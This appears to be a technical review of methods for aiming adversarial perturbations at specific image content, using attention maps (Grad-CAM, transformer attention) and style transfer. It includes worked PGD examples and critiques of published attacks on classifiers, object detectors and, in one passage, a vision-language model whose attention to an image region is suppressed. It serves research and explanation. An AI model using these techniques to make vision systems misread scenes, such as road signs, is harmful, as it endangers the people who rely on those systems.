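# Attention-guided and style-transfer methods for aiming adversarial perturbations at specific content in images

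## Perturbations, attention maps and image style

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a computer vision model give a wrong or chosen output. It is often too faint for a person to notice. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) gives the example of a dog photograph that a classifier labelled "Italian greyhound". Changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range made the classifier label it "whippet". Researchers have studied such perturbations since 2013, first in image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and more recently in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

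Most adversarial perturbations spread over the entire image, and the attack counts as a success if the label changes. Some methods instead try to aim the change at chosen content, such as one object among several, using attention maps and style transfer borrowed from other areas of computer vision. An attention map scores each image location by how much a model relied on it, which helps an attacker decide where to act. Style transfer repaints one image in the colours and textures of another, which can make a large local change look like a natural surface. These methods can be used to cause harm, such as making a car's camera system misread a stop sign, or to protect privacy, such as keeping a vision-language model from describing part of a private photograph.

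### Budgets and goals

The image $x$ is an array of pixel values, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to it, so the model receives $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker allows. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to measure the change. The $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels that differ, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Faint perturbations usually have an $L_\infty$ budget, written $\epsilon$, which allows every pixel to change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$ up or down. The 5% in the greyhound example is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

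The budget can also vary across the image. A mask is an array with one value per pixel that sets where, or how strongly, the image may change. Pixels where the mask is zero keep their original values, and the rest make up the perturbed region.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. "Targeted" refers to the label, not to a region of the image, so a targeted attack may alter every pixel. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that meet a study's stated criterion. Rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable, because a chosen label is harder to obtain than just any wrong label.

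### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel, which tells the attacker whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves each pixel by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any pixel that has left its budget back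 to the nearest permitted value. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. The loss itself goes up.)

As an example, three pixels go through one update with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. A mask has set the third pixel's budget to zero.

| Pixel | Original | Before the step | Gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 127 | +0.003 | 129 | 128 |
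| Second | 60 | 57 | −0.4 | 55 | 55 |
| Third (budget 0) | 200 | 200 | +0.9 | 202 | 200 |

The third pixel does not change, even though it has the largest gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and steps in the opposite direction to reduce the loss on that label. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

The loss $L$ is one possible objective for the attack to optimise. An attacker can replace $L$ with any other differentiable quantity, including an attention map or an internal feature, without changing the rest of the procedure. Most methods that aim a perturbation do some version of this.

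Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst permitted change by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack relying only on gradients would not do much better. However, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), strong PGD attacks may need thousands of steps to measure a model's robustness accurately. A short run that finds no adversarial example in a small region is therefore weak evidence that the region is safe.

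### Access, surrogates and transfer

Computing the gradient in the PGD formula requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can query it repeatedly and learn from its scores, as Li and Chen did. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that it also fools the target model, the one under attack. If it does, this is called transfer.

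Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, measure transfer by a fooling rate. If 100 altered images fool the surrogate model and 60 of those also fool the target model, the rate is 60%. Their glossary also defines the term more loosely, as the share of images that the target model misclassifies, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing two papers.

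Perturbations are usually less effective when transferred to a model other than the one they were computed on. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs; it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. The loss is greater when the two models differ in design. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, computed perturbations on several surrogate models at once, mixing convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, with vision transformers, which cut it into patches. With a basic iterative update, averaging the surrogates' outputs gave a mean success rate of 20.3% on nine transformers and 27.6% on eight convolutional networks. Their method raised these rates to 46.7% and 51.0%.

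### Four things called attention

The word "attention" covers at least four different quantities in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for another.

Grad-CAM is a heat map for one class. Convolutional networks produce feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly each filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer and the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, and compute

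$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $w_k^c$ is the average effect on the class score of turning up feature map $k$. The map $H^c$ is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, and the function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

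Suppose a layer has two feature maps over two positions, left and right, with values (2, 0) and (0, 3). If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is (1, −1.2) and the Grad-CAM map is (1, 0), so the evidence for a cat lies on the left. If the weights for "dog" are −0.3 and 0.6, the map is (0, 1.8). Because the same features give different maps for different classes, an attacker can use Grad-CAM to pick out one of two animals in a photograph.

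A Grad-CAM map is coarse. It had 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so software must stretch it to the size of the image. It also outlines the object poorly. When they drew a box around the map's largest bright area, the top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, of which wrong class labels account for 30.4 points. The map is also specific to the model that produced it. Zou and colleagues used random noise to cover the areas that Grad-CAM marked for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. As they covered more, accuracy dropped by up to 30% on other convolutional networks and by less than 10% on vision transformers.

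Self-attention is part of the model's own computation, whereas Grad-CAM is something an analyst works out afterwards. A vision transformer, as *Filtered-ViT* (2025) explains, splits the image into non-overlapping patches and turns each into a vector. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 of them. The model then mixes information between patches by a formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation:

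$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Each patch has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of one patch's query with another's key gives a score for that pair. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add to one; scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become 0.88 and 0.12. The patch's new vector is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

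Because the self-attention weights in each row add up to one, an attacker who lowers the weight on some patches necessarily raises it on others. Every layer contains several heads, which are parallel copies of the computation with different learned parameters. Each head has a full table of weights from every patch to every other, and none of these tables refers to a class. Showing a single self-attention map therefore requires choosing a layer and a head, or averaging over them, and choosing which rows to read.

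Cross-modal attention links words to image patches. Vaswani and colleagues distinguish self-attention, where queries, keys and values come from the same place, from layers where the queries come from one part of the model and the keys and values from another. When the queries come from text and the keys from image patches, the weights show how much each patch contributed to the processing of each word. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical vision-language model as a visual encoder joined to a language model by a projector, which converts image features into input for the language model. In such designs, patches and words can share one sequence, and the weights from words to patches then serve as cross-modal attention, even though the layer computing them is formally a self-attention layer.

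*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) starts from the observation that people pay more attention to an image's foreground than to its background. Some attacks therefore hide most of a perturbation in the background. Regions that people ignore may still strongly affect a model's output.

### Content, style and the Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced modern style transfer in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), where they rendered a photograph of Tübingen in the style of paintings by Turner, Van Gogh and others. They ran the images through a network trained for object recognition and compared the features in two ways.

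Arrange one layer's features in a matrix $F$, with a row for each filter and a column for each position. If $P$ holds the features of the original photograph, the content loss is

$$L_{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij}-P_{ij})^2.$$

It compares the two images position by position, so it is small only when the same features appear in the same places. The style loss first reduces each image to a Gram matrix, $G = FF^{T}$, whose entries record how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions. For a layer with $N$ filters and $M$ positions, and a style image with Gram matrix $S$, the layer contributes

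$$E = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij}-S_{ij})^2,$$

and the style loss is a weighted sum of these terms over several layers. Gatys and colleagues then searched for an image that minimised $\alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$, with $\beta$ between 1,000 and 10,000 times as large as $\alpha$.

A case with two filters and two positions shows what the Gram matrix keeps:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad FF^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}1+4&3+8\\3+8&9+16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&11\\11&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

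Now swap the two positions, so that the columns change places:

$$F'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad F'F'^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}4+1&8+3\\8+3&16+9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&11\\11&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two arrangements have the same Gram matrix, so the style loss between them is zero, but the content loss is 2. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, that matching Gram matrices amounts to matching two distributions of features, where each position is one sample and the order of the samples does not matter. Some local structure survives because each feature summarises a small neighbourhood of pixels. Style transfer can therefore reproduce a brush stroke without preserving its position in the painting.

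Style statistics therefore carry no location, and a mask has to supply it. Gatys, Ecker and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer*, multiply the feature maps by a mask before computing the Gram matrix. With a mask of (1, 0), which keeps only the first position, the two arrangements above no longer agree:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&9\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}4&8\\8&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

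In their demonstration, style transfer without masks put ground textures in the clouds, and separate masks for sky and ground fixed this. Shrinking the mask to the size of each layer often failed because features near the boundary depend on pixels from both sides, so they also trimmed the mask's edges. This overlap matters to an attacker too. A mask on the features sets where the style loss applies, but pixels just outside the region still influence features inside it, so the optimisation may alter them. To keep those pixels fixed, the attacker needs a second mask on the image itself.

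### Three meanings of "aimed"

An adversarial perturbation can be "aimed" at the region it changes, the objective the attacker optimizes, or the content the model gets wrong after the attack. Suppose an attacker changes only the grass in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and the classifier now names something other than a dog. The perturbed region is the lawn, the objective is the whole image's score for "dog", and the affected content is the dog. Whether the perturbation was aimed at the dog depends on which of these is meant.

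In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked the Inception v3 classifier with white-box PGD, changing only pixels outside a box around the object. In all nine test images, the correct class fell out of the model's top ten guesses. The model classified a hen as a potter's wheel, for example. Its mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. However, nine images is very few, the model had already misclassified one of them before the attack, and the boxes were imperfect, so some of the altered pixels belonged to the objects.

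Li and Chen give a firmer estimate from a black-box attack on three classifiers, using images where at least 10% of the area lay outside the box around the object. The attack succeeded on 100% of images when it could change any pixel and on 90.1% to 94.7% when it could change only pixels outside the box, though the restricted attack took roughly five to twelve times as many queries. The restricted attack works partly because classifiers already use backgrounds as evidence. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that for about 3% of unaltered images, a model classified the foreground alone correctly but gave the full image the wrong class suggested by its background.

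Changing the background is less effective when the attacker can alter only a few pixels. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) allowed changes to one, three or five pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, restricting the changes to the foreground cut the success rate by an average of 5.86%, while restricting them to the background cut it by 58.04%. Attacks away from the main object can still work when they cover a somewhat larger area and have no limit on visibility. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) placed a conspicuous patch on about 2% of the pixels, away from the main object. With valid pixel values and patches that could be reused on new images, they made the chosen wrong class the top answer in 74.1% of trials.

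Karmon and colleagues also computed which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. Much of the required change fell outside the patch, and in some images almost none fell on it. They used pixel gradients rather than Grad-CAM, but their result suggests that any gradient-based map of a fooled image may fail to show which region was perturbed.

Altering the background can also hide many objects at once. *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces the area around the objects with an optimised pattern, so that object detectors, which locate and name each object, find nothing in front of it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues instead let any pixel change to hide a single region from a vision-language model. Their method reduces the self-attention that the region's patches receive and the magnitude of those patches' value features.

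| Method | Perturbed region | Objective | Affected content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothberg and colleagues | Pixels outside the object's box | The classifier's loss on the correct label | The object in the box |
| Karmon and colleagues | A small patch away from the main object | The chosen class's score minus the original class's score | The main object |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | Any pixel | Self-attention and value features for one region's patches | The object in that region |

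The attacker sets the first two columns directly, with a mask and a formula, but the third is an outcome that the experimenter has to measure. This includes checking for collateral change, meaning errors about content the attack was not aimed at. That check is almost impossible with a classifier that returns one label per image. When the model labeled the hen a potter's wheel, it gave no separate answer about the rest of the scene. Detectors and vision-language models can give such answers, so an experimenter can check whether the model still recognizes the lawn after it stops recognizing the dog.

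## Limiting the perturbation to regions marked by an attention map

The usual way to aim a perturbation with an attention map is masked PGD, an ordinary PGD attack whose mask comes from the map.

### Masked PGD step by step

The attacker first runs the unaltered image through the model and computes a map, such as Grad-CAM for the correct class. The attacker then stretches the map to the size of the image and turns it into a mask $m$, usually by giving pixels above some threshold the value 1 and all others the value 0. Each PGD step multiplies the update by this mask:

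$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The projection $\Pi$ works as in ordinary PGD.

Zhang, Wang and Ruan (2020), in *Fooling Object Detectors*, describe a complete version built to stop two detectors from finding any objects. Their map averages the loss gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added, so it scores single pixels and is much finer than Grad-CAM. They keep the pixels whose score exceeds the mean by $\phi$ standard deviations. If four pixels score 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. Setting $\phi$ to 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.58 and keeps two pixels, while raising it to 1 moves the threshold to 0.77 and keeps one.

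They designed the method for a competition that allowed changes to at most 2% of the pixels, in at most ten connected pieces, with no limit on how much a pixel's value could change. A thresholded map tends to be speckled, so they kept a pixel only if half of its neighbours were also selected. If the result still broke the rules, they raised $\phi$ by 0.1 and started again. They then ran PGD inside the mask.

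The entry finished 17th. After reviewing other leading entries, Zhang and colleagues reported that thin lines of altered pixels did more damage than compact blocks while using fewer pixels, and that location mattered less than shape. They suspected that this was because a line crosses the receptive fields of many convolutional filters while a block falls within those of a few, but they did not test this. If they were right, an attention map that picks good locations but produces blobs may be a poor guide for this kind of attack.

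### Hard masks, soft masks and object outlines

A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values in between, so the attacker can favour some pixels without excluding the rest. The effect of a soft mask depends on where it appears in the formula.

The effect of a mask value of 0.5 on a pixel with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 depends on what the attacker multiplies by it. If the attacker multiplies the gradient before taking the sign, the mask has no effect, because halving a number doesn't change its sign. If the attacker multiplies the step, as in the formula above, the pixel moves by 1 each time and needs eight steps instead of four to reach its limit. The mask lowers the limit itself, to 4, only if the attacker multiplies the budget. Two papers may therefore both describe a "soft attention mask" but restrict the perturbation quite differently.

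The attack in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* falls between the hard and soft designs. It uses two hard masks, one for the foreground with a small budget and one for the background with a larger budget. At each iteration it updates and projects the two parts separately, then merges them to compute the next gradient.

The mask can also come from a segmentation network, which outlines each object. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) argues against this because a sharp boundary can make the altered area easier to see, and an outline does not show which parts of the object matter most to the model.

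Lu and colleagues trained a network to produce a soft mask. An encoder compresses the image, one decoder turns the result into noise with a fixed limit, and a second decoder turns it into a mask with values from 0 to 1. The perturbation is the noise multiplied by the mask. Training rotates the classifier's feature vector for the altered image away from the original one while keeping its length about the same, and a penalty on the mask's overall size pushes it to concentrate. Although the network isn't given the objects' locations, the mask in the examples they show was close to 1 on the main objects and close to 0 elsewhere.

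Their first objection applies to any hard mask, and blurring the outline's edge would largely answer it. The second is stronger against sign-based attacks, which change every pixel inside the outline by the same amount. However, an outline follows one object's edges, whereas a Grad-CAM map is coarse and may include background that the model uses as evidence. The outline is therefore better for changing the pixels of one particular object. *SAIF* (2022), which presents an attack on a small number of pixels, likewise uses ImageNet's bounding boxes to check whether its changes fall on the object. It rejects class activation maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM, for this check because they are known to fail in several cases.

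### Why a mask cannot strengthen the best white-box attack

It is tempting to think that concentrating a perturbation on the important pixels makes it stronger. At a fixed budget and with full access to the model, this cannot be true of the best possible attack. Every perturbation that the mask permits is also available without the mask, so

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le m_i\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \qquad\text{for any } 0\le m_i\le 1.$$

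The mask only removes options. This holds for any model and any map, and the same reasoning applies to $L_2$ and $L_0$ budgets.

Limiting a perturbation with an attention mask can weaken the attack even when the attention map is perfect. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score, is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the attacker may lower each pixel by up to 0.1, using all four reduces the margin by $0.1\times(4+2+1+1)=0.8$. A perfect attention map would rank the pixels by weight, but a hard mask that keeps only the top two allows a reduction of 0.6. A soft mask that scales the pixel limits in proportion to the weights, to 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025, allows 0.55.

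The result is different if the attacker must remove a margin of exactly 0.6 and measures the perturbation by its $L_2$ norm, with no limit per pixel.

| Attack | Reduction of each pixel | $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal change to all four | 0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Equal change to the top two | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.141 |
| Best change to the top two | 0.12, 0.06, 0, 0 | 0.134 |
| Best change to all four | 0.109, 0.055, 0.027, 0.027 | 0.128 |

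The masked change has a smaller $L_2$ norm than the equal change (0.141 versus 0.150), but the equal change is a poor baseline. Sign-based PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, which is ideal under a per-pixel limit but makes the $L_2$ norm larger than necessary. The mask removes some of this excess. An attack designed for $L_2$, which moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, does better than either and needs no mask.

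Practical attacks do not always find the best perturbation, and a mask may help by making the search easier. It may also make the perturbation harder to see or help it transfer to another model.

### Claims of smaller perturbations

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to weight a perturbation by attention in *FineFool*. They had noticed that gradient-based perturbations already gather around the contours of objects, and wanted to reinforce this. Their attention map differs from the Grad-CAM and transformer maps described earlier, and it does not refer to any class. They take the features of a shallow layer, stretch them to the size of the image, and multiply them with the image itself to find which feature channels match it. A softmax turns these scores into channel weights. A second product and softmax then give one weight per pixel.

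At each iteration, the method multiplies the gradient by this map, adds the result to a running average of earlier steps, and uses that average to update the image. It does not take the sign of the update, so the map's soft weights keep their effect. It stops once the label changes or any pixel passes its limit, rather than projecting the image back into the perturbation budget.

On 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, FineFool's perturbations were 11% to 19% smaller in $L_2$ size than PGD's, with slightly higher success rates. The advantage nearly vanished against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches directly for small $L_2$ changes. FineFool's perturbations were 4.5% smaller on one network, 2.7% smaller on another and 0.3% larger on the third, and success rates differed by at most 0.3 points. The four-pixel example predicts this pattern. However, FineFool also has its own loss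 function and stopping rule, and Chen and colleagues did not report a run without the attention map.

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger reduction. CAMERAS is mainly a method for drawing sharper attention maps. In a ResNet classifier, Grad-CAM starts from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. To get finer detail, CAMERAS enlarges the input image in several stages, up to about 1,000 pixels on a side, and averages the features and gradients from all the stages. It also multiplies gradients and features position by position, whereas Grad-CAM first averages each gradient map into a single weight. On COCO photographs, the brightest point of the CAMERAS map fell on the right object 69.9% of the time with ResNet-50, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM.

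To use the map $\Psi$ in an attack, they added a penalty to the objective and minimised

$$J(x+\delta,\, y_{ll}) + 50\,\lVert \delta\odot(1-\Psi)\rVert_2,$$

where $J$ is the loss on $y_{ll}$, the class the model considered least likely for the original image. The perturbation can grow freely where $\Psi$ is 1 and pays for its size elsewhere. This is a soft restriction, since a sufficiently useful pixel outside the salient area can still change.

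With ResNet-50 and the whole ImageNet validation set, the norm of the perturbation was on average 56.5% smaller than with PGD, while the model's confidence in the wrong label stayed at 99.99%. However, the penalty would shrink a perturbation even if the map were blank. A fair test of the map would keep the penalty and replace $\Psi$ with a uniform or shuffled version, and a fair test of the attack would include a strong $L_2$ method. The reported comparison with PGD does neither, so it is unclear how much of the 56.5% reduction is due to the attention map.

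### Fewer pixels to search

The case for a mask is stronger in the black-box setting, where the attacker has no gradient to guide the perturbation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values that could be changed, and a mask that keeps a fifth of the pixels reduces this to about 30,000.

In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) limited the perturbation to a hard mask made from a class activation map. They computed the map on SqueezeNet, a small network that served as the surrogate model, and kept every pixel with a nonzero value. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for perturbations inside the mask. It maintained 50 candidates, combined and mutated them for 200 generations, and kept those with the best trade-offs between a low score for the correct class and a small $L_2$ size. Each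 candidate consisted of a list of pixels to change and a list of how far to change them.

With 10,000 queries per image, the attack reduced accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images from 77.1% to zero for ResNet-101 and from 78.4% to zero for Inception-v3. Boundary Attack, an older black-box method, left ResNet-101 with 30% accuracy after 125,000 queries. The two results are hard to compare directly because Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 110 times smaller, with an average $L_2$ size of 0.036 against 3.96.

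There is little evidence that the mask itself helps. Wang and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without it on one randomly chosen image, and the masked version looked less noisy after both 5 and 200 generations. They also compared their attack with an earlier evolutionary one on 30 images, and theirs did clearly better, but the two attacks differed in the search algorithm as well as the mask. The algorithm probably matters a good deal, because two standard evolutionary algorithms used in its place still fooled the networks on two test images, but with larger changes.

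A search can also focus on part of the image without an attention map. *Guessing Smart* (2018) modifies Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original. It builds a soft mask from the remaining difference between the two images and recomputes it at every step, so that the search concentrates on pixels that still differ a lot from the original. The paper mentions masks based on salient features as a promising next step. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which uses only the model's outputs, changed a small subset of highly salient pixels and reported success rates close to those of white-box attacks.

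*Superpixel Attack* (2025) makes the search easier while still changing every pixel. It first raises every pixel to its limit, then flips the direction of the change in one area at a time and keeps each flip that increases the loss. The first area is the whole image, and later ones are superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels. Because every pixel can still move by the full budget, the fixed-budget argument does not count against this method. The method suggests that black-box attackers who want a smaller search may do better to group pixels than to exclude them.

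### Transfer to other models

The fixed-budget argument also does not cover transfer, because the best perturbation for a surrogate model may not be the best one for the target model. In the four-pixel example, suppose the surrogate has weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 as before, but the target has weights 4, 2, −1 and −1. Lowering all four pixels by 0.1 reduces the target's margin by only 0.4, because lowering the last two raises it. Lowering just the first two reduces it by 0.6. A mask helps here because it keeps the pixels whose weights have the same sign in both models.

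Experiments offer only modest evidence that attention maps pick out such pixels in practice. FineFool transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack in five of six pairings of surrogate and target, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, and slightly worse in the sixth. The gap was much larger when Chen and colleagues placed an image-transforming defence in front of Inception-v3, with FineFool succeeding on 58.6% of images and Carlini–Wagner on 32.9%. But some figures in that comparison are inconsistent. With a blurring defence, for instance, FineFool's success rate and the model's remaining accuracy sum to about 120%.

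Lu and colleagues trained their mask-and-noise network against ResNet-18 and tested its images on other classifiers, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 17.6% on MobileNetV2 and from 90.4% to 31.7% on GoogLeNet, but stayed at about 49% on EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121. They showed the mask's effect only through example pictures, so the transfer could be due to the feature-based objective alone. Their white-box comparison is also weak, because PGD left ResNet-18 with 78.4% accuracy while the single-step FGSM left it with 8.9%. A multi-step attack should not do so much worse than a single step, and the near-perfect similarity scores of the PGD images suggest that this version barely changed them. The clearest benefit of the learned network is speed, since it processed about 27 images a second and PGD processed fewer than one.

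Masks may also hurt transfer between different model designs, because a mask fitted closely to the surrogate could miss areas the target uses. Zou and colleagues' noise experiment, described earlier, showed that the areas Grad-CAM marks for a convolutional network matter much less to vision transformers.

### Visibility

Restricting a perturbation to the regions marked by an attention map leaves most of the image untouched, which can make the change harder to notice. But the pixels a model relies on often belong to the main object, where people also look. Researchers have responded to this in opposite ways.

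Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, wanted to stop classifiers from recognising the scene in a private photograph without spoiling the picture, so they moved the perturbation away from salient areas. Their map came from a network trained to predict where people look, so it described human attention rather than the classifier's. They set the mask to zero wherever a viewer was likely to look, and also in flat areas such as clear sky, where noise stands out. They found the flat areas with an edge detector, then used FGSM to change the remaining pixels.

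This made the attack much weaker. With a budget of 5% of the brightness range, the classifier still recognised 73.5% of the scenes. It recognised 45.8% under their second method, which changed every pixel and used an aesthetics model to guide the changes. The gain in appearance is hard to judge, because the aesthetics score hardly responded to noise. In a separate check, a perturbation strong enough to ruin the pictures lowered the average score only from 4.26 to 3.98. Linardos and colleagues also pointed out that altering an image can change where people look, and that the edge detector treated a horizon as a busy area, which left some flat regions exposed.

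In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued that black-box attacks had gained efficiency by allowing perturbations that are easy to see. They proposed confining the perturbation to a small salient region, because a small area may be enough if the model is sensitive there.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, combined the two considerations in a white-box attack that changes one square patch. To choose the location, they slide a window over the image and add up

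$$\frac{\text{Grad-CAM value for the correct class}}{\text{human sensitivity}}$$

for the pixels inside it. They estimate sensitivity from local contrast, so it is high in smooth areas and low in textured ones. Suppose the pixels on a dog's smooth collar have a Grad-CAM value of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 10, and those on its shaggy coat have 0.5 and 2. The coat scores 0.25 per pixel and the collar 0.09, so the patch goes on the coat even though the model relies more on the collar.

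The attack then optimises the original pixels towards a chosen wrong class, while penalising changes in sensitive places. Each update uses one gradient value for all three colour channels and scales it by the pixel's existing colour, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue.

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with "toaster" as the chosen class and a patch covering 14% of the image. They compared it with masked PGD, which could change each pixel in its patch by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. The visual difference in the table is a learned measure of how different the patch looks from the original, and lower is better.

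| Model | Success, masked PGD | Success, IAP | Visual difference, masked PGD | Visual difference, IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| VGG16 | 96.5% | 99.1% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Swin Transformer Base | 70.5% | 99.4% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

They also showed pairs of original and altered images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants picked out the altered image 94.5% of the time for masked PGD and 4.2% for IAP. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a large change to a small region can go unnoticed, even by people who are looking for it.

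IAP is weaker evidence for attention maps. It does not limit how much a pixel can change, so its higher success rates do not contradict the fixed-budget argument. Dutta and Zhang also credit most of the invisibility to the colour-preserving update, which would work at any location. Success also depends on patch size, dropping to 72.2% on Swin Transformer Base when the patch covered only 2% of the image.

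### Maps that mark pixels the network cannot use

All these methods assume that the map shows where the model gets its evidence. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this assumption on a VGG16-style classifier. They fixed at zero all the weights that connected the lower part of its last feature maps to the output, so they knew that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not influence the prediction. The network still learned to classify ImageNet with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

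They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. Seven of the eight CAM methods they tested highlighted the invisible animal to some degree.

This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at both the top and the bottom of the image, but the network uses only the top. The gradient is 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, and Grad-CAM averages these to get a weight of 1. Multiplying the feature map by this weight gives (1, 1), so the bottom appears as important as the top.

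Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the error by dividing the $L_2$ norm of the map's invisible part by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set of images and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM gave the visible part more weight, though far from perfectly. EigenCAM, another method in the family, scored 51.7% and 55.8%, no better than a uniform map.

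Only HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and features position by position, scored zero. In the small example it correctly gives (2, 0). But on the test network it made the opposite mistake, leaving its maps blank over 61% of the image, including a large area that the network could use. CAMERAS also multiplies position by position, but it was not among the methods tested.

In masked PGD, a mask that includes unusable pixels wastes part of its area, because the loss gradient at those pixels is zero and the attack never changes them. This matters most under a tight limit on the number of pixels, such as the 2% in Zhang and colleagues' competition. A mask that leaves out usable pixels stops the attack from changing pixels it could have used. A white-box attacker can detect unusable pixels by looking at the loss gradient inside the mask, but finding usable pixels that were left out requires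 running the attack again with a larger mask.

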